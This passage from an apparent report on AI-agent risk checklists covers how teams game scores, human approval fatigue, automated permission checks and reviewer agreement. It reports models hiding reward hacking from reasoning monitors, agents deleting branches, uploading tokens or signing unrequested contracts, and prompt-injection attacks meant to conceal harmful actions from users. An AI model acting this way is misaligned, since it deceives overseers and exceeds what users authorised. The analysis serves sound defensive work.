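The claim lowers the score far more than limiting the agent does. In the tool-misuse example, changing one label takes off 3.3 points. If the team somehow removed all ten agent properties, the score would fall by only 0.5, from 9.9 to the CVSS score of 9.4, unless the changes lowered the CVSS score too.

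OWASP has two rules against abuse of the "strong" label for mitigations. The default rating is no mitigation, because safeguards for agents are often incomplete, untested or easy to bypass. To be rated "strong", a safeguard must be in place, validated and consistently effective under real operating conditions. Where applicable, it must also fail closed, meaning that the action is blocked if the safeguard breaks down.

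The "Partial" mitigation rating is easier to abuse. It covers safeguards that nobody has validated against realistic attacks, yet it lowers the score by 17%, enough to keep every finding out of the Critical band. Elsewhere, OWASP says that assessors should assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated safeguards, so a team with an untested filter would get the reduction under one passage but not the other. The company should decide in advance which passage applies.

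OWASP also makes it optional to record the mitigation factor alongside the final score. A manager who sees 6.6 may not know that the same finding scored 9.9 before someone rated the safeguards strong. It would be better to report both scores and use the unmitigated one to decide how closely to examine the agent, since that examination should establish whether the safeguards work.

The threat multiplier creates a similar temptation. OWASP's example of an attacker who gradually changes an assistant's goal scores 7.1 with the default multiplier of 0.97. If the team called the attack only theoretical, the multiplier would drop to 0.50 and the score to 4.7. A team can truthfully say it knows of no working attack if it has never looked for one.

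### How many answers a team has to change

The form of the rule affects how much gaming it takes to escape. For the inbox assistant that sends its own replies, which has yes answers to questions 1, 2, 3 and 5, the example rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Answers the team must change to pass |
|---|---|
| All-of (questions 1 to 3) | 1 |
| Ordered questions | 1, if it is the answer to question 3 |
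| Tally (three or more) | 2 |
| Any-of (any yes) | 4 |

By this count, any-of rules resist gaming best. ARC is similar, because a team must lower every rating of 3 to leave the high tier, and at least three facts about Email-Bot could each justify a 3. But rules that resist gaming this way also trigger many needless reviews, and they can discourage improvement, because a team that would have to remove four properties to gain anything may not bother to remove one.

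An all-of rule gives the opposite incentive, because one real change is enough to pass. That is appropriate for data theft, since removing one part of the trifecta stops the attack. But one false answer is also enough to pass, so a company that uses the Rule of Two should focus its checks on the "no" answers of agents that report exactly two properties. With a tally, the equivalent group is the agents one point below the cut-off. In the example with 1,000 agents, 263 have a score of 2, and the company could check only their "no" answers instead of reviewing each agent in full.

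### Simple and complex rules for banks

Bank regulators have decades of experience with rules that the assessed parties try to get around. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else has to. Regulators require a minimum amount relative to the bank's assets, which they can measure in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ sum of (asset × risk weight)

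The leverage ratio resembles a tally, because it treats a government bond and a risky loan alike.

In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England describe how the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, became more complex. The 1988 version took 30 pages and used five risk weights, from zero to 100%. Banks learned to exploit these broad categories. Later versions let banks calculate the weights with their own models. By 2010 the rules filled 616 pages, and the number of calculations a large bank needed had risen from fewer than ten to several million. Haldane and Madouros argue that this detail gave banks almost unlimited scope for arbitrage, meaning satisfying the rule without reducing the risk. The definition of capital also expanded to include new financial instruments, in which investors lost confidence during the 2008 crisis.

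According to Kwak (2012), supporters of simple rules consider them easier to monitor and harder to game, while supporters of complex rules think a complicated world needs them. Haldane and Madouros tested part of this disagreement by asking which pre-crisis ratio better predicted bank failures.

| | Large global banks | Insured US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 100, each with over $100 billion in assets | About 8,500, mostly small regional banks |
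| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Leverage ratio | Lower in the failed banks, by 1.2 percentage points on average | No statistically significant link with failure |
| Risk-weighted ratio | No statistically significant difference | Lower ratios predicted failure |

The simple ratio did better than the complex one for the large, complex banks and worse for the small ones. The definition of failure also differed. For the large banks it included government rescues, while for the US banks it meant only receivership, in which an official takes over the bank.

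Haldane and Madouros give two possible explanations for the reversal. US banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, and risk-weighted ratios would reflect that better. Or complex measures may work better where risks are easier to estimate. To help choose between these explanations, they compared models of US bank failure that used either five standard indicators or only one. When they fitted the models to 100 banks, the five-indicator model predicted other banks' failures worse than every single-indicator model. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than the model using only a liquidity indicator, the share of assets a bank can quickly turn into cash. This is good evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the leverage limit had pushed banks into riskier assets, so gaming remains a possible explanation.

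*Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) also concludes that simple methods can sometimes do better than complex models for setting capital requirements, especially when data are limited. *Homo heuristicus in the financial world* (Neth, Meder and colleagues) offers a fast-and-frugal tree for identifying fragile banks. These results are not fully independent, because Gigerenzer co-wrote both papers, and Haldane and Madouros based their analysis of the large banks on preliminary work by Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia, who also co-wrote *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*.

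The title of Haldane and Madouros's speech refers to a dog that catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. A frisbee doesn't change course to escape the dog. Hertwig and colleagues quote the philosopher Kim Sterelny on this difference: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Before the crisis there was no international limit on leverage, so many of the large banks had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratios. The ratio's good record in 2008 may therefore overstate how well it predicts failure once it becomes a binding rule.

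#### Using both rules

A bank can meet a leverage limit while replacing safe assets with riskier ones that pay more. A risk-weighted limit prevents this only if the weights are right. In the invented example below, a bank has capital of 4 and must keep a leverage ratio of at least 4% and a risk-weighted ratio of at least 8%. Bonds have a weight of zero, and the true weight of the loans is 100%.

| Assets | Weight the bank uses for loans | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Result |
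|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in bonds, 50 in loans | 100% | 4% | 8% | Meets both |
| 100 in loans | 100% | 4% | 4% | Fails the risk-weighted limit |
| 200 in loans | 25% | 2% | 8% | Fails the leverage limit |
| 100 in loans | 50% | 4% | 8% | Meets both |

Each limit stops a manoeuvre that the other misses. The last row shows that a bank can still get past both by doubling its risky loans and halving their reported weight. Together, the limits restrict how much a bank can gain by gaming them, but don't eliminate the gain. Haldane and Madouros recommend putting the ratios on a more equal footing for this reason, though they think the leverage ratio is the better main rule for the largest banks.

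A company could pair its agent checklists in the same way, for example by requiring an agent to satisfy the Rule of Two and score below a set AIVSS threshold. The Rule of Two gives no credit for a filter that detects malicious text, so a generous mitigation label wouldn't help an agent with all three properties pass. The AIVSS score would give some weight to memory or self-modification in an agent that passes the Rule of Two. As with the banks, a false answer that affects both rules could still get an agent through. Requiring both would also lead to more needless reviews than using either alone.

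### How training hid shortcuts

A measure can lose its meaning even if nobody tries to game it. For example, AI models sometimes learn reward hacking during training, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. They may mention the shortcut in their written reasoning. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training also acts directly on that reasoning.

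Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during a run, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by how often it talked about hacking would have seen a large improvement.

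In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows that the effect can occur, but not how common or large it is elsewhere.

Some checklists ask whether a monitor has found signs of cheating in an agent's reasoning. A clean result is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model against that monitor or a similar one, so the reviewer should ask how the developer used the monitor as well as what it found.

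### Making false answers more expensive

In the drafting assistant example, the team gained nine days by renaming the memory and only four by switching it off. The company can try to ensure that teams gain more time by switching the memory off than by renaming it.

One way to make a checklist harder to game is to ask about properties that are hard to fake. The company can check its own systems to see whether an agent has a password for the mail server, but whether the agent has "strong guardrails" depends largely on who describes them. Haldane and Madouros found that measures using the market value of a bank's shares predicted failure better than accounting measures did. This may be partly because outside investors set the market value, while a bank has some discretion over its accounts.

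Software can go further by enforcing the answers. If answering "no" to the memory question makes the software delete everything the assistant has stored at the end of each session, a team gains nothing by calling the memory a cache, because it loses the memory anyway. Likewise, an agent whose team says it can't send mail would get no access to the mail server. OWASP recommends giving an engineer the job of turning assessed properties into enforceable limits on tools, autonomy and memory. This works well for permissions but less well for properties such as opacity, because no setting can make an agent's decisions easy to trace.

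When a rating requires judgement, someone outside the development team should give it. In OWASP's scheme, developers supply the technical details, a security lead validates the scores, and a committee with members from several departments classifies the agent. The security lead still depends on what the developers disclose, so an independent reviewer is most useful when they can access the running agent.

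Independent scorers can be lenient too. In 2009 the UK's financial regulator asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same hypothetical portfolio, and Haldane and Madouros suggest repeating the exercise internationally. A company could similarly ask each of its reviewers to score the same invented agent. If one department's reviewer rates it Medium and the others all rate it High, the company should recheck that department's real agents.

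#### Random audits

Audits make false answers risky instead of impossible. Suppose the company audits a share a of the agents that pass, and an audit always exposes a renamed memory. A team that gets caught has to go through the review after all and waits another 20 days as a penalty. Renaming the memory then gives the team an average gain of

9 × (1 − a) − 21 × a = 9 − 30a days.

Switching off the memory gives a team a guaranteed gain of 4 days, so it becomes a better choice than a false answer once the company audits more than one-sixth of its agents, or about 17%. Without the penalty, the company would have to audit more than half. If audits exposed only half of the false answers, it would have to audit more than a third even with the penalty. The penalty should be mild where a question is ambiguous, because it will also fall on teams that made an honest mistake.

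Checklists are easier to game when the review date is known in advance. US banks once made their accounts look healthier on known reporting dates. After an 1869 change in the law, regulators asked for reports on surprise dates to prevent this. A team could similarly switch off an agent's memory for its launch review and turn it back on the following week. Checking permissions at random times would make this much harder, and software can do it with little effort.

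### Should the criteria be secret?

Keeping a company's rule secret doesn't reliably stop teams from aiming just below the cut-off, because teams can infer the rule from the verdicts. If the rule is a tally, a team whose agent has five yes answers can resubmit it with one fewer each time and will know the cut-off after at most four resubmissions. Teams can also compare results.

Secrecy also hinders real improvement. If a team doesn't know that sending messages without approval counts against its agent, it has less reason to remove that behavior. Outsiders can't point out a missing property or a badly worded question in a checklist they can't see. They may also distrust rules they can't follow. Haldane and Madouros cite a survey in which more than half of investors did not understand or trust banks' risk weights.

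A company can publish the properties, their definitions and the cut-off and still get most of the benefit of secrecy if it hides which agents it will audit, when, and which attacks it will try. A team can then prepare for an audit only by making its answers true and its safeguards effective against attacks it hasn't seen. The company would have to change the attacks regularly, because each audit reveals some of them to the team.

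## When does a completed checklist give false assurance?

A completed checklist gives false assurance when it leaves people more confident in an agent's safety than it justifies. This can happen even when a team answers every question honestly. The cause can be the list itself, a safeguard that rarely works, or the way someone reports the result.

### What a pass leaves out

Meta lists mistakes, excessive privileges, made-up facts, spam and help for attackers among the dangers that its Rule of Two doesn't address. An agent that satisfies the rule can therefore still pose a lot of risk. One of Meta's example agents writes and runs code across a company's internal systems and can change production systems, yet it passes because filters keep out material from untrusted authors.

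Those filters wouldn't stop the agent from making a serious mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help and went further than the user intended, with no attacker involved.

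An agent can also exceed its task while using only permissions it has. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices an expiring software subscription and tries to renew it. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor that amount, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent is allowed to make payments would miss the unrequested contract.

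The earlier screen of 1,000 agents shows how a pass can mislead. Of the 793 agents that passed, one was dangerous, or about 0.13%. Suppose that figure covers only data theft, and that 2% of all agents will cause serious harm through their own mistakes, whatever their checklist score. About 16 of the 793 will then do so, which raises the share of dangerous agents among those that passed to about 2.1%. A manager who takes 0.13% as the chance of any serious harm underestimates it by a factor of about 17.

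### When approval is only a click

A safeguard can be in place and still stop very little. Human approval is the most important example, because both the Rule of Two and AIVSS are more lenient when a person approves an agent's actions. Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly, but a yes/no item doesn't record how often that happens.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful. Researchers have to plant harmful requests to find out whether people notice them.

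The study of paid testers mentioned earlier did this, and 13.6% of them refused the dangerous command. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making an automated alternative the default.

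Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans over quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

Some approval prompts also give users too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

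#### Better prompts

In other cases, the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

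The researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
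| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra information. Whether stating the consequence helps further is uncertain. It reduced harmful approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They may do worse at work, where harmful requests are much rarer and people can face hundreds of prompts.

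#### Feeling in control

Letting people write their own rules may not help either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

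The group that decided on every action blocked 60% of the seven extra actions, while the group that set its own rules blocked 40%. The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the extra actions it was asked about. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited more people for the second group alone. Also, not every extra action was harmful. For instance, most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

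People in all the groups also reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between confidence and performance. They gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly influenced. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, although 75.3% were confident they could perceive the risks of AI. Neither study measured confidence after a checklist, but both suggest that a company shouldn't rely on supervisors' sense of control.

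#### What an approval item is worth

In the earlier invented example, an attack on an agent succeeded in 7.2% of attempts. If a person had to approve the final step and refused it 13.6% of the time, the success rate would fall only to 6.2%. The agent could still count as supervised on a checklist that records "human approval: yes". The Rule of Two doesn't count filters as a safeguard, but it does count human approval, even though the approver may refuse only about one harmful request in seven.

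Approval also covers only the action described in the approval request. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo its reading of sensitive records or prevent it from disclosing them by another permitted route.

### Letting software approve routine actions

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which relies on an AI model's judgement. In the tester study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

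Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm.

Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automated checking is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The miss rate depends heavily on the test. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, Anthropic's earlier version missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026)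 used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the checker missed 81%, partly because it didn't check edits to files inside the project.

Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of synthetic attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. But "automated check: yes" can give the same false assurance as "human approval: yes" if a company never tests the check on its own agents' work.

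Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It makes sense for most companies to let software handle routine requests and ask people about a few serious ones, with a prompt that states the consequence. The checklist should record how many planted harmful requests each safeguard caught, not only whether it exists.

### Decimals that the ratings can't support

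A score can also create false assurance by looking exact. The AIVSS calculation starts from ratings that establish only an order, so a partial rating need not be worth exactly 0.5. OWASP nevertheless says that the decimals in AIVSS reflect the rigour of its calculation.

Email-Bot's illustrative ratings include three full and four partial. The table shows how its score changes if a partial rating counts for more or less than half.

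| Value of a partial rating | Sum | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 6.9 | Medium |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | High |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 7.9 | High |

The reviewer's answers are identical in all three rows, but the severity band changes, so OWASP's advice to go by the band doesn't help here. It would be more honest to report Email-Bot as "High, but Medium if partial ratings count for less".

Removing the numbers doesn't solve the problem. A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood rating with a damage rating. Suppose a company counts a yearly chance of 10% or more as high likelihood and a loss of $100,000 or more as high damage. The risk is High if both ratings are high and Medium if only one is.

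| Agent | Yearly chance of an incident | Damage | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $900,000 | Medium | $81,000 |
| B | 11% | $110,000 | High | $12,100 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although B's expected loss is less than a sixth of A's. Moving the boundaries would correct this pair but create the same error for other pairs. Wherever the likelihood boundary lies, an agent just below it can cause enormous damage, while one just above it causes barely enough damage to count as high.

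The errors are worst when the most likely incidents are also the least damaging. If every agent in a company resembled either A or B, the matrix would be wrong about every pair with one of each, while a coin toss would be right about half the time. Agents could easily fit this pattern, because close supervision may make incidents rarer among the most powerful ones without making each incident less damaging.

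### The same checklist in two surgical studies

The best-known evidence on whether a completed checklist makes a difference comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the World Health Organization's 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied the adoption of such lists, mostly a Canadian version, in hospitals across the province. Both compared results before and after the checklists were adopted.

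| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Before | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The declines in the first study were statistically significant. Those in Ontario were not, but this doesn't prove that the checklists had no effect. The 95% interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the observed decline was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the interval rules out a reduction of nearly half, like the one in the eight hospitals.

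The mix of procedures could explain part of the difference. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, and day surgery carries little risk of death. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients also fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

The way hospitals introduced the list differed too. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from its managers and a full-time data collector. Before introducing the list, the research team told each site where its care was deficient. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran a training or education programme, so a complete lack of preparation isn't the explanation either.

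#### Real use or ticked boxes

Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that the surgeon Lucian Leape questioned these figures in an editorial published with the study. If staff ticked the boxes without doing the work, the study would provide little evidence of what the checklist can achieve when they use it properly.

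The reported figures also come from the first half of 2013, but every hospital in the study had introduced its checklist by September 2010. The figures therefore don't show how consistently staff used the checklist in the months that Urbach and colleagues analysed.

Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff actually carried out six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% afterwards. This was a large improvement, but even in a closely managed study, staff missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients.

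Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have affected the results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, reports a 36.6% relative fall in deaths from a more recent study of all acute hospitals in Scotland. The checklist's effect is also hard to isolate there, because Scotland introduced it as part of a wider safety programme.

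The Ontario result matters to a company that plans to make a checklist compulsory, even if Leape is right. It estimates what happened in the first months after hospitals adopted the list under ordinary conditions, including any careless use. The company can expect similar problems with procedural items in its agent programme, such as "a person reads each message before it goes out". It should check a sample of the messages instead of counting completed forms.

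A scoring checklist can also mislead reviewers who use it carefully. Scoring an agent doesn't change it until someone acts on the score, and even a perfectly completed form can put a dangerous agent in the lowest tier.

### Wording that limits false assurance

"Passed" and "approved" invite readers to assume more than the reviewer checked. A short statement of the limits gives them less room to do so. Here is an invented example for the inbox assistant that only drafts replies and keeps a memory:

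| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Not flagged for data theft by email. This is not a finding that the assistant is safe. |
| What the reviewer checked | The assistant reads outsiders' text and private mail. It tried to send a message in a test, and the mail server refused. |
| Who checked it | A security reviewer tested the permissions. The development team described the memory, and nobody has tested it. |
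| How long the result lasts | Three months, or until anyone changes the model, tools, permissions or memory. |
| What remains unexamined | Mistakes in drafts, and false payment details that planted text could introduce. |
| Unknown | Whether opening a draft can load images from outside websites. |
| Worst outcome before another decision | The assistant puts false information in its memory and repeats it in later drafts. |

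The separate row for unknowns matters because people can easily treat a blank answer as a "no". Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that labels actions "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and its strictest setting blocks unknown actions as well as violations. A company could likewise check an agent further when an answer is unknown, instead of passing it.

The last row comes from OpenAI's advice to ask what an agent can complete before someone or something independent must decide again. OpenAI also recommends recording what should trigger a new review, since a review date alone won't prompt one when someone adds a tool the following week.

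Even a careful statement may not have the intended effect. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent by making it seem transparent. Before adopting a form like this, a company could show it to a few managers and ask whether the assistant might still cause a wrong payment. If they answer no, the wording needs more work.

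## How can a checklist be tested against what agents do?

To find out whether a checklist's results are right, a company should first check whether different reviewers reach the same verdict on the same agent. If they often disagree, the checklist can't give all of them accurate predictions. The company can then compare the verdicts with what agents do, work out whether the reviews are worth their cost, and measure whether the checklist improves decisions.

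### Agreement between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers independently apply the same checklist to 100 agents.

| | Second reviewer: high risk | Second reviewer: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: high risk** | 40 | 15 |
| **First reviewer: low risk** | 15 | 30 |

The two reviewers agree on 70 agents, but they would agree on many even if they were guessing. Each rates 55% of the agents high. If they guessed in those proportions, they would both choose "high" for 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of agents and "low" for 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, so they would agree on 50.5%.

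Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, it is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the reviewers achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ = (0.70 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With only 100 agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.58. The verdict on 30 of the 100 agents depends on who reviews them.

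Two reviewers can agree on most items and still have a modest kappa. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90, but kappa is only 0.44 because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. If both raters passed everything, kappa would be undefined. Any-of rules can have this problem. The example rule flags all four invented agents, so two reviewers would agree on every verdict even if they understood the questions differently. A company should therefore calculate kappa for each question and for the final verdict.

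With three or more tiers, the company must also decide how much worse a large disagreement is than a small one. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.74 when small disagreements counted much less than large ones. The researchers chose the weighting before comparing the ratings, as a company should. But seven items are too few for a reliable estimate, since agreement on one more would have raised the 0.74 to 0.87.

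Early results for AI agents show poor agreement between raters. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) asked two experts to rate 75 skills for medical research agents. The experts gave the same rank to only 28 skills, and their weighted kappa was 0.27.

Some disagreements come from vague questions. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), several AI models judged medical text. They agreed fairly well on whether it stated a dose, which they could recognise from the wording (0.70 on a related agreement scale), but much less on whether it involved a high-alert medication, which takes clinical judgement (0.19). Similarly, "Does the agent have a password for the mail server?" should get more consistent answers than "Are its guardrails strong?"

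Clearer questions won't make reviewers' verdicts consistent if they disagree about what is acceptable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts assessed an AI's answers about mental health. They agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, partly because they held different views about what an AI should do. If a company's reviewers disagree about whether an agent may make payments unsupervised, someone has to set a policy before they can apply the checklist consistently.

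#### How consistently people use CVSS

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so disagreement about that score carries over into AIVSS. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four common security flaws each. One of the ratings, called scope, records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws examined for scope, users split about 60/40 between the two answers, which is barely more agreement than random answers would produce.

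When 59 of the users rated the same problems again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings from their first ones.

Years of experience with CVSS didn't improve accuracy. Users were more accurate if they consulted the official documentation during assessments or knew how it handles difficult cases, but about 30% had never read it. A company could apply this finding to its own checklist by printing the relevant definition and a borderline example next to each question.

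Wunder and colleagues studied version 3.1 of CVSS. AIVSS requires version 4.0, which replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for damage to other systems. These ratings may be clearer than scope.

The AIVSS formula can also hide disagreement between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers give the same flaw CVSS scores of 5.0 (Medium) and 7.0 (High). If the agent's ten properties add up to 9.0, the final scores are 9.4 and 9.6, both Critical, so the reviewers seem to agree. A test of AIVSS should therefore compare the reviewers' CVSS scores and property ratings as well as the final bands.

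Reviewers could disagree about an agent's properties even in the designers' own examples. In one, someone plants false material in a database that a public relations agent consults. OWASP gives the agent a full point for self-modification, although its scoring guide reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A reviewer who gave the agent none for self-modification would lower the score from 8.9 to 8.4, which is still High.

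#### Scoring autonomy from code

A company can rely less on judgement by using an agent's code to answer some of the checklist's questions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this with ten applications that use AutoGen, a software framework for building agents. Three researchers inspected the code without running it and rated each application on five attributes, with three possible levels for each. For example, AutoGen has a setting that determines whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only about when to stop, or never asks.

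Overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of kappa to more than two raters. The results for each attribute were:

| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| How the application coordinates its agents | 0.67 |
| When it consults a human | 0.65 |
| How restricted its environment is | 0.60 |
| How easily someone can observe what it does | 0.47 |
| What actions it can take | 0.30 |

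Raters agreed least on actions, which are probably the most important attribute for judging potential harm. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, which makes the available actions harder to identify. Kappa may also have been low because the applications were so similar. Eight of the ten ended up at the highest level for actions, so raters would often have agreed by chance, and a few disagreements would have lowered kappa sharply.

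A setting can also be misleading, because an application may consult a person at the top level while several agents underneath it work without human input. The company also can't tell from the code how an agent will respond to unusual requests or changes in its surroundings. Code inspection is therefore a good way to check permissions and settings, but the company still needs to see what the agent does.

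### Choosing what the checklist should predict

A company should define the outcome the checklist should predict before it looks at any results. The outcome could be "an outsider obtains private data through the agent within a year" or "the agent causes a loss of more than $10,000 within a year". A checklist may predict data theft well and costly mistakes badly, so choosing afterwards would let the company pick whichever outcome made the checklist look better. Reviewers should also finish scoring before they know the outcomes, because someone who has heard about an incident may give that agent a higher risk score.

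Incident records show real harm, but serious incidents are rare and the records often include only systems that went wrong. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) compares a machine-learned severity score with the costs of 87 recorded AI incidents. The rank correlation was 0.58, so threats with higher scores tended to cost more. This is useful evidence about severity, but it doesn't show whether the score can separate harmful systems from harmless ones, because all 87 cases were incidents. The score also had a rank correlation of 0.63 with CVSS ratings, but that shows agreement with another score, not with actual harm.

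Red-team tests, in which specialists attack a system, produce results much faster, but those results depend on the attackers' skill and on what counts as success. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack in most of the 41 scenarios had to pass two checks. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI judge checked criteria that always included whether the agent's reply concealed this from the user. An attack could therefore fail if the agent did the harmful thing but told the user. A company concerned about data theft would want to count those cases too, because the data would already have been stolen.

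Neither kind of evidence easily shows which property caused the harm, because agents that read strangers' emails, for example, may also have more tools, busier users and weaker models than other agents. An experiment can separate these influences.

### A factorial test of the Rule of Two

A factorial experiment builds one version of an agent for every combination of properties and gives all the versions the same tasks. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) used this design to study performance rather than risk, switching three tools on and off in all eight combinations to see how each tool affected an agent's ability to translate mathematics into a proof-checking language.

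The Rule of Two also has three properties, so testing it requires 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of an agent. For an inbox assistant, the researchers would vary whether it reads strangers' mail, whether it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and whether it can act outside the conversation without approval. They would then plant instructions in the strangers' mail and record how often serious harm followed.

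The harm rates below are invented to show what different theories predict. Every theory predicts that the version with all three properties causes harm in 24% of tasks, so testing that version alone couldn't show which one is right.

| Properties present | Harm only in combination | Each property adds risk | Untrusted input decides |
|---|---|---|---|
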